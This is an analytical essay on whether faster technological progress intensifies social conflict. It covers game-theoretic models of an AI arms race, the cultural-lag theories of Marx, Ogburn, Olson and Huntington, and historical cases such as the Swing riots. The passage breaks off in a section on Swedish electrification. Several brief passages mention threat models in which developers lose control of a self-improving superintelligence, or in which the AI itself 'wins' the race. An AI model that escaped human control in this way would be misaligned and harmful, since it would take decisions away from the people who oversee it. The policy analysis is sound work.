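# Arms races in AI adoption and the claim that faster technological progress intensifies social conflict

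## The claim, and what it takes for a competition to be a race

According to a proposed law of history, the faster technology develops, the more intense social conflict becomes, whether through strikes, riots, hostile politics or war. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), people usually express this idea as an arms race, in which companies and countries hurry to build and use AI because their rivals are hurrying too. Strictly, an arms race is a competition in which one side's gain in relative strength is the other's loss, so when both sides build, their efforts cancel out. The competition between Britain and Germany to build battleships before 1914 is a standard example.

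Nobody seems to have stated as a law that faster technological progress intensifies social conflict, though several writers have come close. *Historical Materialism*, by the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin, holds that growth in a society's productive forces constantly disturbs its equilibrium, and that a new settlement follows each disturbance. *Technological Revolutions and the Political Economy of Time* (Prodanov, 2020) argues that every industrial revolution has compressed time and brought contradictions into the economic system. *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes* (Nazaretyan, 2009) proposes a "techno-humanitarian balance" between technological power and the cultural rules that restrain it, but this idea concerns the power of technology rather than the speed of its progress. Marx tied revolutions to productive forces outgrowing property relations, and Stalin expected class struggle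 to intensify as socialism advanced, but neither named the speed of technological progress as the cause.

### Level, pace and acceleration

The claim is ambiguous partly because of the word "faster". A technology has a level (how good it is now), a pace of progress (how much it improves per year) and an acceleration (how much that yearly improvement is growing). If the claim is about level, conflict grows as technology becomes more advanced, so people with missiles fight worse wars than people with spears. If it is about pace, conflict is high wherever technology is changing quickly, however advanced it is. If it is about acceleration, the damage comes from progress speeding up, because people who plan on the basis of last year's changes keep finding that this year's are bigger.

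A rich country in which little has changed for twenty years has a high level of technology (A) but a low pace of progress (A′). A country whose machines improve by the same large step every year has a high pace but no acceleration (A″). Conflict there should stay high if pace matters, but progress should not fuel conflict if only acceleration matters. These two readings are easy to confuse because, if conflict depends on A′, it *increases* over time only while A″ is positive. A chart on which unrest climbs as progress speeds up therefore fits both readings, and only a stretch of fast, steady progress can separate them. Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the units, since a technology that doubles every year has a constant pace in percentage terms and a growing one in absolute terms.

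Sociologists have run into the same difficulty. In *What is Social Acceleration*, Hartmut Rosa points out that another scholar first defines acceleration as more than the speeding-up of all social processes, then as faster travel, and then as goods and people moving more often.

Most arguments about AI depend on the pace reading because they start from a forecast of very rapid change. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of them gave at least even odds that, within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks, technology would be developing more than ten times as fast. Rendall and colleagues list effects that could reduce conflict and others that could increase it. Growth could ease tensions and reduce scarcity, and AI could help to monitor arms agreements, but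 uncertainty about who is ahead could make states afraid of each other.

The claim also has to specify who is in conflict. Firms and their workers can come into conflict over new machines, groups within a country over who gains and who loses, and states over power. The claim could be true of one of these conflicts and false of the others. Rivalry between two companies is different from all three, because it can be intense, with both spending enormous sums to get ahead, without anybody going on strike or to war.

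"Going fast with AI" can refer to development, deployment or adoption. Development means building a system, deployment means releasing it for use, and adoption means using it in one's own work. A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable models of its time, develops and deploys AI, while a hospital, a bank or an army adopts it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), drawing on the historian Alex Roland, describes two points at which people make choices, first when inventors make a technology available and then when users decide whether to use it. A country can stay out of the contest to build the best models and still hurry to adopt them, and the rewards for speed may differ between the two.

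### Two games

A race is a competition in which each side gains by going faster whatever the others do, or believes that it does. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers a way to check whether a competition fits this definition. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the prisoner's dilemma to lay out the view, which it rejects, that a country should hurry to be first with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

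**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B goes slow, A gets 3 by going slow and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by going slow and 2 by going fast. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by going slow. A competition with these payoffs is a race. Trust does not help, because even if A were certain that B would go slow, A would still do better by going fast.

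Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a different payoff table fits the contest for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They call it a trust dilemma, but its older name is the stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a hare alone.

**Stag hunt**

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
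| **A goes fast** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B goes slow, A now gets 10 by going slow and only 2 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by going slow and 1 by going fast. A's best move is therefore to copy B. Both going slow and both going fast are stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do.

To work out how much trust A needs, let p be the probability A assigns to B going slow. Going slow then gives A 10p on average, and going fast gives 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Going slow is better when p exceeds 1/9, or about 11 per cent. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, A would have to be more than 50 per cent sure. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspectors policing an agreement need not be perfect, because the worse a race is compared with joint restraint, the less confidence each side needs. This calculation does depend on the sizes of the numbers, which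 nobody has measured.

They prefer the stag hunt because they think a race would be terrible even for the side in front. A rival might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished, the leader might lose control of what it had built, or the few people in charge of the system might seize power at home. All of these dangers grow with the military advantage that superintelligence would bring, which is the motive for racing.

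A single model can produce both tables. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) imagine two states that each choose to race or to pause, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. When the two are nearly level and the harm from losing control seems small compared with the winner's prize, the only stable outcome is a race. If the harm seems greater, the contest can become a stag hunt, and if it seems greater still, both states pause voluntarily. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Governments act on the harm as they perceive it, so two governments with different fears may be playing different games.

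### Whether going fast serves the winner

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, reached a similar result by adding one rule to a toy arms race, which turned it into a stag hunt. In the original game, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a side with more weapons than the other takes everything the other owns, which is 10 units. A side that builds alone therefore gains 9, a side that doesn't build while the other does loses 10, and if both build, each loses 1, so building is better whatever the other side does. Grace then supposes that any building may destroy what both sides own. If the chance of ruin is 50 per cent, building alone is worth −1 on average, which is worse than the 0 from joint restraint, but building when the other side builds is worth −6, which is still better than the −10 from not building.

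Under these rules, the change comes when the risk of ruin passes 45 per cent, and above 90 per cent building makes no sense even if the other side builds. Grace points out that she made up the numbers, so the thresholds are no guide to real decisions. But they do show that two people can agree on every rule of the game and still disagree about whether it is a race, if one puts the risk at a few per cent and the other thinks ruin is nearly certain.

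Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that one side in an ordinary arms race could at least get ahead and win, but that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared it to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because another might sprint less carefully. She had also built a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between safety and capability. In one of its settings, AI that its makers have failed to align with human goals has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the opponent puts everything into speed, and a player who puts everything into safety gives up a 50 per cent chance of finishing first. The player's best response is still to put everything into safety, because half of that work also protects the opponent's system, and a fairly safe victory for the opponent is better than a reckless victory for the player.

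Many people are building AI as fast as they can, but Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people can race without being in a situation that rewards racing. For example, cities might compete to drag the biggest wooden horse through their own gates, but nobody could tell from watching other cities do it whether the horses held treasure or soldiers.

The argument's weak point is who bears the danger. Grace grants in Time that researchers and investors who want fame and fortune may care a great deal whether Meta beats Microsoft, even if most people do not. If the danger falls mainly on outsiders, it is an externality, a harm that the people deciding do not count, and the race between companies is real enough for those taking part.

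Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that countries need not race by correcting the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. They cut the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not come to dominate anyone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only because a country now gets 3 whether or not it races against a rival that holds back. Against a rival that races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing never does worse. The game becomes a stag hunt only if racing alone is worth less than joint restraint, which means that racing must harm the country that does it, even when its rival holds back. Grace thinks it would, as do Katzke and Futerman, and most of the disagreement is over this point.

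### Electricity, bombs and self-improving machines

In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander questions whether countries gain much by getting a technology first. Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power stayed the same, and every developed country now has electricity. He says much the same of cars and computers. Nuclear weapons are his exception, because a state either had the bomb or did not. When the United States invented stealth bombers, its rivals had planes that were only somewhat less stealthy, and Alexander expects a two-year lag in AI to be like that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a related point about finishing lines. Countries compete over economic growth, but "there is no GDP race". The only plausible finishing line they can find for AI is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

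This historical argument is persuasive for the leading countries but less so for the rest. Having electricity and cars is part of what "developed" means, so we would expect all developed countries to have them. Countries that industrialised late were often ruled in the meantime by those that had industrialised early. A contest can also do a lot of harm while it is under way, even if no one wins a lasting advantage.

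Alexander's pattern would break if AI, unlike electricity, could improve itself. An AI system might design a better one, which would design a better one still, until a six-month lead became impossible to close. He was sceptical because computing power is often the limiting resource. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility more seriously. They note that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering and that this cycle of improvement could extend to the design and manufacture of chips, though they also report the objection that brilliant ideas must still pass through procurement and production.

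If self-improvement does happen quickly, winning becomes more valuable, but the winner also becomes less likely to benefit. Alexander thinks that developers whose system rewrote itself overnight would have no opportunity to debug it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a decisive advantage requires some human group to remain in control, and that a rival could steal the leading model and catch up. Self-improvement is therefore a good reason to doubt the comparison with electricity, but it gives little reason to be confident that moving faster is worthwhile.

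Belief can produce racing even where the incentives would not. In the stag hunt above, A goes fast once its confidence in B drops below one in nine. B sees this and goes fast too, and each now has proof that the other could not be trusted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy in this way. In 2025 they saw no race to AGI under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, talent still moved between countries, and many developers published their models for anyone to use. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. Some of those who spread the narrative have money at stake. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the biggest technology companies promote the idea of a race with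 China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

### What would count as evidence

Testing the claim requires cases where the pace of technological progress differs but the level of technology is roughly the same. The 2020s and the 1820s differ in too many other ways to make a good comparison. A better one is between two neighbouring districts, or two industries in the same decade, where technology advanced quickly in one and slowly in the other. Cases where technology did not change matter as much as those where it changed quickly, because if people fought just as hard in both, pace was not the reason.

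Conflict then needs its own measure, such as riots, sanctions, battle deaths or days lost to strikes. Research budgets can't serve as a measure of social conflict, because companies that spend more tend to get better models sooner. A chart of spending against improvement would show only that spending works.

The hardest part of testing the claim is establishing the direction of cause. The war in Ukraine has compressed the development cycles of autonomous weapons from years to months, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), and armies elsewhere have since moved money into such systems. A plot of drone technology against casualties would show the two rising together, with much of the causation running from the war to the drones. A third factor can also drive both. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, in *Rise of the War Machines*, found that world population, contact between regions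 and enabling advances such as ironworking and horse riding strongly predicted changes in military technology, while the size and governance of individual states did not. More people in closer contact might well fight more wars whatever weapons they had. The most convincing test would therefore use a case where the pace of technology changed for reasons unrelated to the conflict, such as a machine that reached one district and not the next for reasons that had nothing to do with how angry people there already were.

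## When technology changes faster than institutions adapt

Fast technological progress may cause conflict partly because laws, customs and property rights tend to suit the technology of their time. When the technology changes, people live for a while under rules that no longer fit it, and they may fight over what should replace them. The delay before laws, skills and customs catch up is called the adjustment lag. Theorists have blamed conflict on it since the nineteenth century, though they disagree about whether the speed of change matters.

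### Marx, Stalin and Ogburn

Marx, in *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, gave the best-known version of this argument in 1859. Every society has productive forces, roughly its tools, skills and labour, and property relations, which settle who owns the tools and who works for whom. The property relations at first help the productive forces grow, but at a certain stage they turn into "fetters", and an era of social revolution begins. For example, guild rules that suited small workshops would get in the way of a factory owner who wanted to hire anyone able to mind a machine.

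In the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, Marx ties revolution to the level of technology. He writes that no social order perishes before it has developed all the productive forces it has room for, so revolution comes when technology reaches a threshold, however long that takes. Faster progress would bring revolution sooner, and a century of fast progress might contain more revolutions than a century of slow progress, but the preface does not imply that any of them would be fiercer.

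Stalin's thesis that class struggle sharpens as socialism advances has almost the same form as the claim about technology. In April 1929 he told the Communist Party's leading committees that the dying classes would sense that their last days were near and resist with everything they had. The thesis served to justify repression, and in 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced it as a theoretical excuse for mass terror. The historian Timothy Snyder points out that evidence could not disprove it, because any problem could be blamed on enemies and their work could be taken as proof of progress. A law about technology would be just as untestable if its supporters treated every riot as confirmation and every quiet year as a sign that unrest was coming.

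In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn distinguished material culture, such as factories and machines, from the "adaptive culture" of laws, customs and beliefs that people use to adjust to it. He thought that material culture usually changes first and adaptive culture follows after a delay, which he called cultural lag and tried to measure. For example, clearing forests made sense when American settlers had plenty of trees. By about 1875, industrial and population growth had made conservation the better policy, but the country did not adopt it until after 1900, which Ogburn counted as a lag of at least a quarter of a century.

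Ogburn's most detailed case was industrial accidents, which killed around 25,000 American workers in 1913. Injured workers had to sue their employers for compensation, and a commission in Ohio found that payment took more than a year on average. Germany had introduced automatic compensation in 1884, so a solution was already known. Ogburn thought the United States was slow to adopt it because most state legislatures met only every second year, and because the people who needed a reform were often not the people who would have to pay for it.

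Judging when a law has become outdated is harder than identifying when a machine has arrived. Ogburn admitted that he could not easily show that electing legislators by district had suited one period and not another. People who call a law outdated have usually already decided which law should replace it. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that critics attacked the concept of cultural lag as subjective, and attributes its long survival to the way it let social scientists take sides while appearing impartial.

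### A model of the lag

A little arithmetic shows what the lag theory implies about pace. Suppose technology advances by v points a year, and institutions close a share k of the gap each year. Then:

next year's gap = (1 − k) × this year's gap + v

The gap stops changing when the amount institutions close each year, k × gap, equals the amount technology adds, v, so it settles at v/k. If technology advances by 10 points a year and institutions close 20 per cent of the gap each year, the gap settles at 10/0.2 = 50 points, or five years of technological progress.

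If the pace doubles to 20 points a year, the gap rises to 60 after one year and 68 after two, and eventually settles at 100. Institutions are still five years behind, but those five years now contain twice as much change. Measuring the lag in years, as Ogburn did, would therefore miss the effect of a faster pace.

If technology accelerates, with v growing at a rate g, the gap approaches v/(k + g). With g at 5 per cent, the gap is 40 points when v reaches 10, compared with 50 under steady progress, because part of it built up when technology was moving more slowly. But it keeps growing by 5 per cent a year, doubling roughly every fourteen years, whereas the gap levels off at any steady pace, however fast. Ogburn expected acceleration. Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* describes his view that inventions accumulate exponentially because each new one adds to the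 number of possible combinations.

This assumes that k stays the same. If the pace doubles but institutions also start closing 40 per cent of the gap each year, the gap stays at 50. This could happen if the new technology helps officials do their work, or if they pay more attention to bigger problems. The model could also be too optimistic, because it assumes that institutions do more when they are further behind. A legislature that meets every second year may have time for only a limited number of reforms. If institutions can advance by only 8 points a year while technology advances by 10, the gap grows by 2 points every year even if technology does not accelerate.

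A gap does not always lead to conflict, either. One of Ogburn's examples was the Hopi of Arizona, who lived on top of steep mesas, probably for protection against raids. The raids had stopped about fifty years before he wrote, but most of the Hopi still lived there, and women still carried heavy jugs of water up the slope every day. Ogburn reported no fighting over this lag. Industrial accidents were different, because the delay harmed workers while saving employers money. A gap leads to conflict only when some people lose by it, others gain from it or refuse to pay to end it, and the two sides lack an accepted way to settle the matter.

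### Olson and Huntington on rapid change

In *Rapid Economic Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, the economist Olson (1963) argued that fast growth can destabilize poor countries. American officials in the early 1960s generally believed that growth would make these countries peaceful, and Olson collected statements of this belief. Fast growth moves people out of the class, village or guild in which they grew up. Some become poorer and resent it. Others become rich but find that the old families still have the prestige and the political power. Growth also draws people into cities, where agitation is easier and ideas spread faster.

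Olson thought that rapid growth could even make most people poorer (*Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, The American Interest, 2006). If five families each earn 10, and one family's income rises to 40 while the other four fall to 8, the average rises from 10 to 14.4, but the typical family loses a fifth of its income. Investment can have a similar effect because people have to consume less to pay for it, and so can inflation, because prices tend to rise faster than wages. A country that has never had mass unemployment is also unlikely to have built up much relief for the unemployed. Olson concluded that the United States should help very poor countries improve slowly and steadily, and avoid speeding up growth in those already about to take off.

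Olson chose examples that fitted his argument, including Russia before 1917, Cuba before Castro, and Czechoslovakia between the wars, which had both the strongest economy in central Europe and a large Communist vote. He also cited the rising Communist vote in Czechoslovakia after the Second World War, when the government controlled the elections. The American Interest defends his argument as at least half right but doubts that the pace of growth was the decisive factor. West Germany and Japan grew very fast after 1945 and became more stable, which the magazine attributes to clear rules that the Allies imposed. Olson thought it absurd to explain political instability by growth alone.

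In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that the disorder in Asia, Africa and Latin America came from rapid social change that brought new groups into politics while political institutions developed slowly. According to Carnegie Endowment (2011), the book challenged the optimistic American assumption that growth, political institutions and cultural values all improved together. Huntington expected highly developed societies to have less conflict, but he thought the process of modernising was destabilising and would cause more conflict when it happened quickly.

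He summarised the mechanism in three ratios:

- social frustration = social mobilisation / economic development
- political participation = social frustration / opportunities to move up
- political instability = political participation / political institutionalisation

Social mobilisation is what happens when people move to cities, learn to read and follow the news, and so come to want more. Institutionalisation is the strength of parties, legislatures and other bodies that can deal with their demands. Substituting each ratio into the next gives:

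instability = mobilisation / (development × opportunities × institutionalisation)

These equations show where Huntington differs from Olson, though no one could calculate with them because their terms have no units. Economic development is in the denominator, so it reduces frustration unless people's hopes rise faster than their incomes. Huntington also repeated Olson's list of ways growth can unsettle a country, and concluded that the relationship was complicated.

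Huntington had some evidence that change had sped up. By one historian's dates, modernising leaders took 183 years to consolidate power in England and 89 in the United States, but an average of 29 in 21 countries that started in the early twentieth century. This suggests that the later countries had to deal with several crises at once, while England had faced them one at a time. These dates are weaker evidence about technology, because many of the later countries were adopting machines and medicines invented elsewhere long before.

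### What the cross-country studies found

Ivo and Rosalind Feierabend tested these ideas in the 1960s by scoring countries for political instability, based on counts of events from strikes and riots to coups and civil war. They and others then compared the scores with how quickly each country was modernising. Huntington collected the results, and the table shows the most relevant ones. A correlation of 1 means two things rise together perfectly, 0 means they have no straight-line relationship, and a negative number means one falls as the other rises.

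| Speed of change in | Countries | Correlation with instability or deaths from political violence |
|---|---|---|
| Several indicators of modernisation combined, 1935–62 | 67 | +0.65 |
| Primary school enrolment | 70 | +0.61 |
| National income, 1935–62 | 70 | −0.34 |
| Economic output, 1950s | 53 | −0.43 |
| Economic output, countries below $500 a head | 34 | −0.07 |

Countries where schooling, literacy and urbanization rose quickly had more unrest, while countries whose economies grew quickly had less. The link between economic growth and less unrest nearly disappears when richer countries are excluded, because those countries were both peaceful and fast-growing at the time.

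A correlation of 0.65 means that the speed of modernisation accounts statistically for about 42 per cent of the variation in unrest. But the studies with positive results have trouble separating how fast a country was modernising from how modern it already was. A country where 95 per cent of adults can read cannot raise its literacy rate by much, so the countries changing fastest on such measures were mostly those that had started low. These countries were also poor and often newly independent, with weak governments, and any of these conditions could have caused the unrest. The modernisation data also run to 1962, while the unrest they are supposed to explain dates from 1955 to 1961, so some of the modernisation came after the unrest. A later study that followed countries over time, *Is Modernization the Engine of Political Instability?*, found that modernisation and instability were positively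 related but that each could cause the other, and that in some countries instability affected modernisation but not the reverse.

*Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) used changes in rainfall to estimate how economic growth affected the risk of civil conflict in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. A simple comparison of growth and war proves little, because war damages an economy and investors may leave when they expect one. In the median country of sub-Saharan Africa, farmers irrigated only 1 per cent of cropland, so a dry year meant a bad year for the whole economy. Since war doesn't change rainfall, these swings in growth could not have been caused by war. When growth fell by five percentage points, the risk of a civil conflict with at least 25 deaths rose the next year by more than 12 percentage points, an increase of about half.

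They suggest that bad years leave more young men without work, which makes it easier for militias to recruit, and that poor states are too weak to stop the militias. The effect was not significantly different in countries that were richer, more democratic or more ethnically diverse. This fits poorly with Huntington's view, which implies that stronger institutions would absorb more of the shock, though the sample may have contained too few strong states to show a difference.

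Ciccone (2011), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a comment on the study, argued that its use of year-to-year changes in rainfall was misleading. Suppose a country normally gets 1,000 millimetres of rain, then gets 1,200 in one year and 1,000 in the next. Rainfall has dropped by 17 per cent, but there has been no drought. If fighting follows in the third year, this measure would link it to the drop, even though the unusual event was the earlier wet year. In the original data, Ciccone found that conflict was more likely two years after heavy rain, and that low rain in the previous year did not significantly raise the risk. In data extended to 2009, he found no robust link between rainfall and civil conflict.

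Miguel and Satyanath had already replied to an earlier version of this critique. In *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict*, they blamed its results on faulty computer code, outdated conflict data and questionable statistical methods. The dispute leaves the size of the effect in doubt. Even if the original estimate is right, it doesn't refute Olson, who thought that both rapid growth and rapid decline were destabilising, because a straight line fitted to the data cannot show higher risk at both extremes.

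None of these studies measured the pace of technological progress, and economic growth is a poor substitute for it. An economy can grow because of good rains, higher oil prices or the end of a war. It can also grow by installing machines that other countries have used for decades, as much of the world did after 1945. Conversely, a new technology may ruin one trade and enrich another while total output barely changes, and we might expect conflict in such cases. The economist Simon Kuznets argued that modern technology also forced changes in institutions and ways of life, since it did not fit with illiteracy, slavery or the large extended family. National income does not measure how hard it was for people to make those changes.

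### A century of progress in a decade

The lag theory has returned in the debate about AI, now applied to much faster technological change. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's research effort has been growing by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that the number of AI systems developers could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, because computing power for running AI was growing 2.5-fold and the number of systems each unit of it could run was growing tenfold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore grow far faster than it ever has.

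One thought experiment about faster technological change compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In it, scientists test an atomic bomb about 200 days after discovering nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

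Faster technological progress is dangerous because some things, such as human thought, conversation and parliamentary schedules, do not speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

In the lag model, this means raising v from 10 to 100 while k stays at 20 per cent. The gap would grow from 50 points to about 450 after ten years. If AI advisers helped institutions close 40 per cent of the gap each year, it would still reach about 250. Even institutions that caught up completely once a year would fall 100 points behind between adjustments. They would have to adjust several times a year to keep the gap at 50 points.

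MacAskill and Moorhouse do not conclude that rapid progress would be worse than ordinary progress. They want people to prepare for it by, for example, building AI tools that improve decisions, removing rules that stop governments from using them, and agreeing in advance on how to share power. In the model, these measures would raise k or do some of the adjusting early. They also expect mathematics and computer science to advance faster than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, so some institutions would have longer to prepare than others.

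David Manheim, who writes about AI risk and cooperation, worries about pace for a different reason. He argues that people learn to cooperate when they play the same game repeatedly under rules they understand. They can cope with chance, as dice players do, if they know the odds. Cooperation becomes much harder when a new technology changes what each side stands to gain or lose, because the players may no longer agree on which game they are playing.

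In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, A gets 1 point more than under joint restraint by going fast while B goes slow. But if B then goes fast in every later round, A gets 1 point less than under joint restraint in each of them. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if A expects at least one more round on average, which requires at least an even chance after each round that the game will continue. If a new technology is likely to change the rules before the next round, the punishment may never come, and A does better by going fast now. In this example, the pace of change makes cooperation harder even though neither side has become greedier or more hostile.

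Manheim argues from game theory and historical analogy, and he has no measurements of how quickly rules can change before cooperation fails. He also discusses nuclear weapons, which changed the rules of war within a few years, but he thinks the threat of mutual destruction then pushed the great powers towards restraint. So a sudden change can make cooperation easier if everyone understands the new situation and sees that fighting would be disastrous. He is more worried about technologies, including AI, that affect many parts of life at once in ways nobody can foresee.

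### Whether slow growth is more dangerous

Some people think stagnation is the greater danger. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) reports, at second hand, that the investor Peter Thiel believes growth helps people cooperate because everyone can gain from it, whereas in a stagnant economy one group's gain tends to be another's loss. Suppose two groups each receive half of an economy worth 100. If the economy grows by 3 per cent and one group's share falls to 49 per cent, that group still receives about 50.5, slightly more than before. Without growth, it would receive only 49 and have a reason to fight for what it lost.

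The African study supports this view, if its result holds, because it found a higher risk of conflict in bad economic years. The argument works best for disputes about income, if the gains reach most people, which Olson doubted. It does not work for disputes about rank, such as which of two states is stronger or which of two elites governs, because growth cannot give both sides a larger share.

The essay that reports Thiel's view tentatively disagrees with it. Trade, democracy and tolerance may come from being rich rather than from getting rich quickly, so reaching the same wealth more slowly might bring the same benefits and leave more time to learn. If people in the Middle Ages had raced to the verge of building advanced AI, they would have had to handle it with medieval politics and philosophy. But the essay also takes seriously the possibility that slow growth leads to war. If a stagnant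 economy set off an AI arms race, slowing growth would have made AI arrive sooner.

Manheim objects to treating progress as one thing with one speed, as both sides often do. Manheim would like societies to build housing, energy and transport quickly while deciding deliberately and collectively whether to develop AI that is smarter than people. In principle, incomes could then grow without the rules changing too quickly. This would be much harder if AI became the main source of growth, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, because a country that moved more slowly on AI would also give up the growth that is supposed to keep its politics calm.

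## Labour-replacing machines and unrest

Workers are often the first to feel the gap between a new technology and old institutions, when a machine can do their job. An employer who buys the machine needs fewer people, so some workers lose their income, and those who stay have less bargaining power because the machine could replace them too. Unrest may not follow if workers can move to other jobs at similar pay. Those without that option have a reason to fight, but they also need the means, such as a union, a village full of people in the same position, or a party that wants their votes.

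The pace of job losses matters because some workers leave every trade each year anyway. In a hypothetical trade of 100,000 workers, 5,000 retire or retrain each year. A machine eliminates 20,000 of the jobs, either slowly or quickly.

| Invented example | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs removed per year | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Workers who retire or retrain per year | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Years until 20,000 jobs have gone | 5 | 2 |
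| Workers dismissed in total | 0 | 10,000 |

The trade ends up equally mechanised in both cases, so the dismissals come entirely from the pace. A faster pace causes dismissals only above a threshold. If losses rise from 2,000 to 4,000 jobs a year, employers still dismiss nobody, but if they rise from 4,000 to 8,000, employers dismiss 3,000 people a year. The effect may also be temporary, because once the machines stop spreading, 5,000 places open up each year again, enough to take back all the dismissed workers in two years if employers want them.

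Slow change has losers too. In the slow case, employers hire 1,000 newcomers a year instead of 5,000, so over five years 20,000 young people have to look for work elsewhere. They would find it much harder to organise than 10,000 dismissed workers who know each other, because they are scattered and most will never know which job they would have had.

### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

In August 1830, farm workers in Kent began the largest wave of unrest in English history, which grew to more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, many of them arson. It became known as the Swing riots after "Captain Swing", the fictitious leader whose name appeared on the rioters' threatening letters. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, and a worker with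 a horse-driven machine could do the work of five.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales to test whether the machines caused the riots. They located machines through farm surveys and newspaper advertisements, such as notices of farms for sale. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one.

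This comparison could mislead, for example if farmers avoided buying machines where their workers already seemed angry. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and they also had fewer riots. Before 1830, when few machines were in use, the two kinds of parish had similar amounts of unrest. Soil type is unlikely to have affected unrest in any other way, so this is good evidence that the machines were a cause.

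The size of the effect is much less certain. The soil method gives 6.4 to 6.6 extra riots for each extra machine, while the simple comparison gives about 0.4. Even the lower soil estimate of 6.4 is too high for the machines in the data, because the roughly 600 machines would then account for 3,840 riots, and the data contain only about 3,000. Most machines probably never appeared in print, since only 36 (11 per cent) of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had published an advertisement mentioning one. If the records included one machine in nine everywhere, each real machine would account for roughly 0.7 riots.

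The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where workers could leave for other jobs. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, so that labourers could no longer keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth treat these results as suggestive because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups of parishes. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems become more important as technology destroys more jobs. England had an early welfare system, the Poor Laws, but it was under increasing strain by the time of the riots.

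This evidence concerns how many machines a parish had and gives little information about how quickly they arrived. Caprettini and Voth counted any machine recorded between 1800 and 1829, so a parish that mechanised in 1812 looks the same in their data as one that mechanised in 1829. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought it more quickly from about 1810. The riots came in 1830, after bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Caprettini and Voth believe speed mattered, and they contrast the sudden loss of winter work with the gradual disappearance of telephone operators. But they studied only one episode, with no slower mechanisation of threshing to compare it with.

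The riots may also have slowed technological change. A 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that areas with riots adopted new technology and filed patents more slowly for decades afterwards. The result deserves less weight because the published article leaves it out. If it is right, riots caused by fast progress may slow later progress.

### Strikes along the Swedish power grid

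Electricity reached Swedish workplaces quickly. Fewer than 5 per cent of parishes were connected to a power grid in 1906, and more than 40 per cent were by 1916. Sweden was also becoming one of the most strike-prone countries in the industrial world, but that does not by itself show that workers were resisting the new machines.

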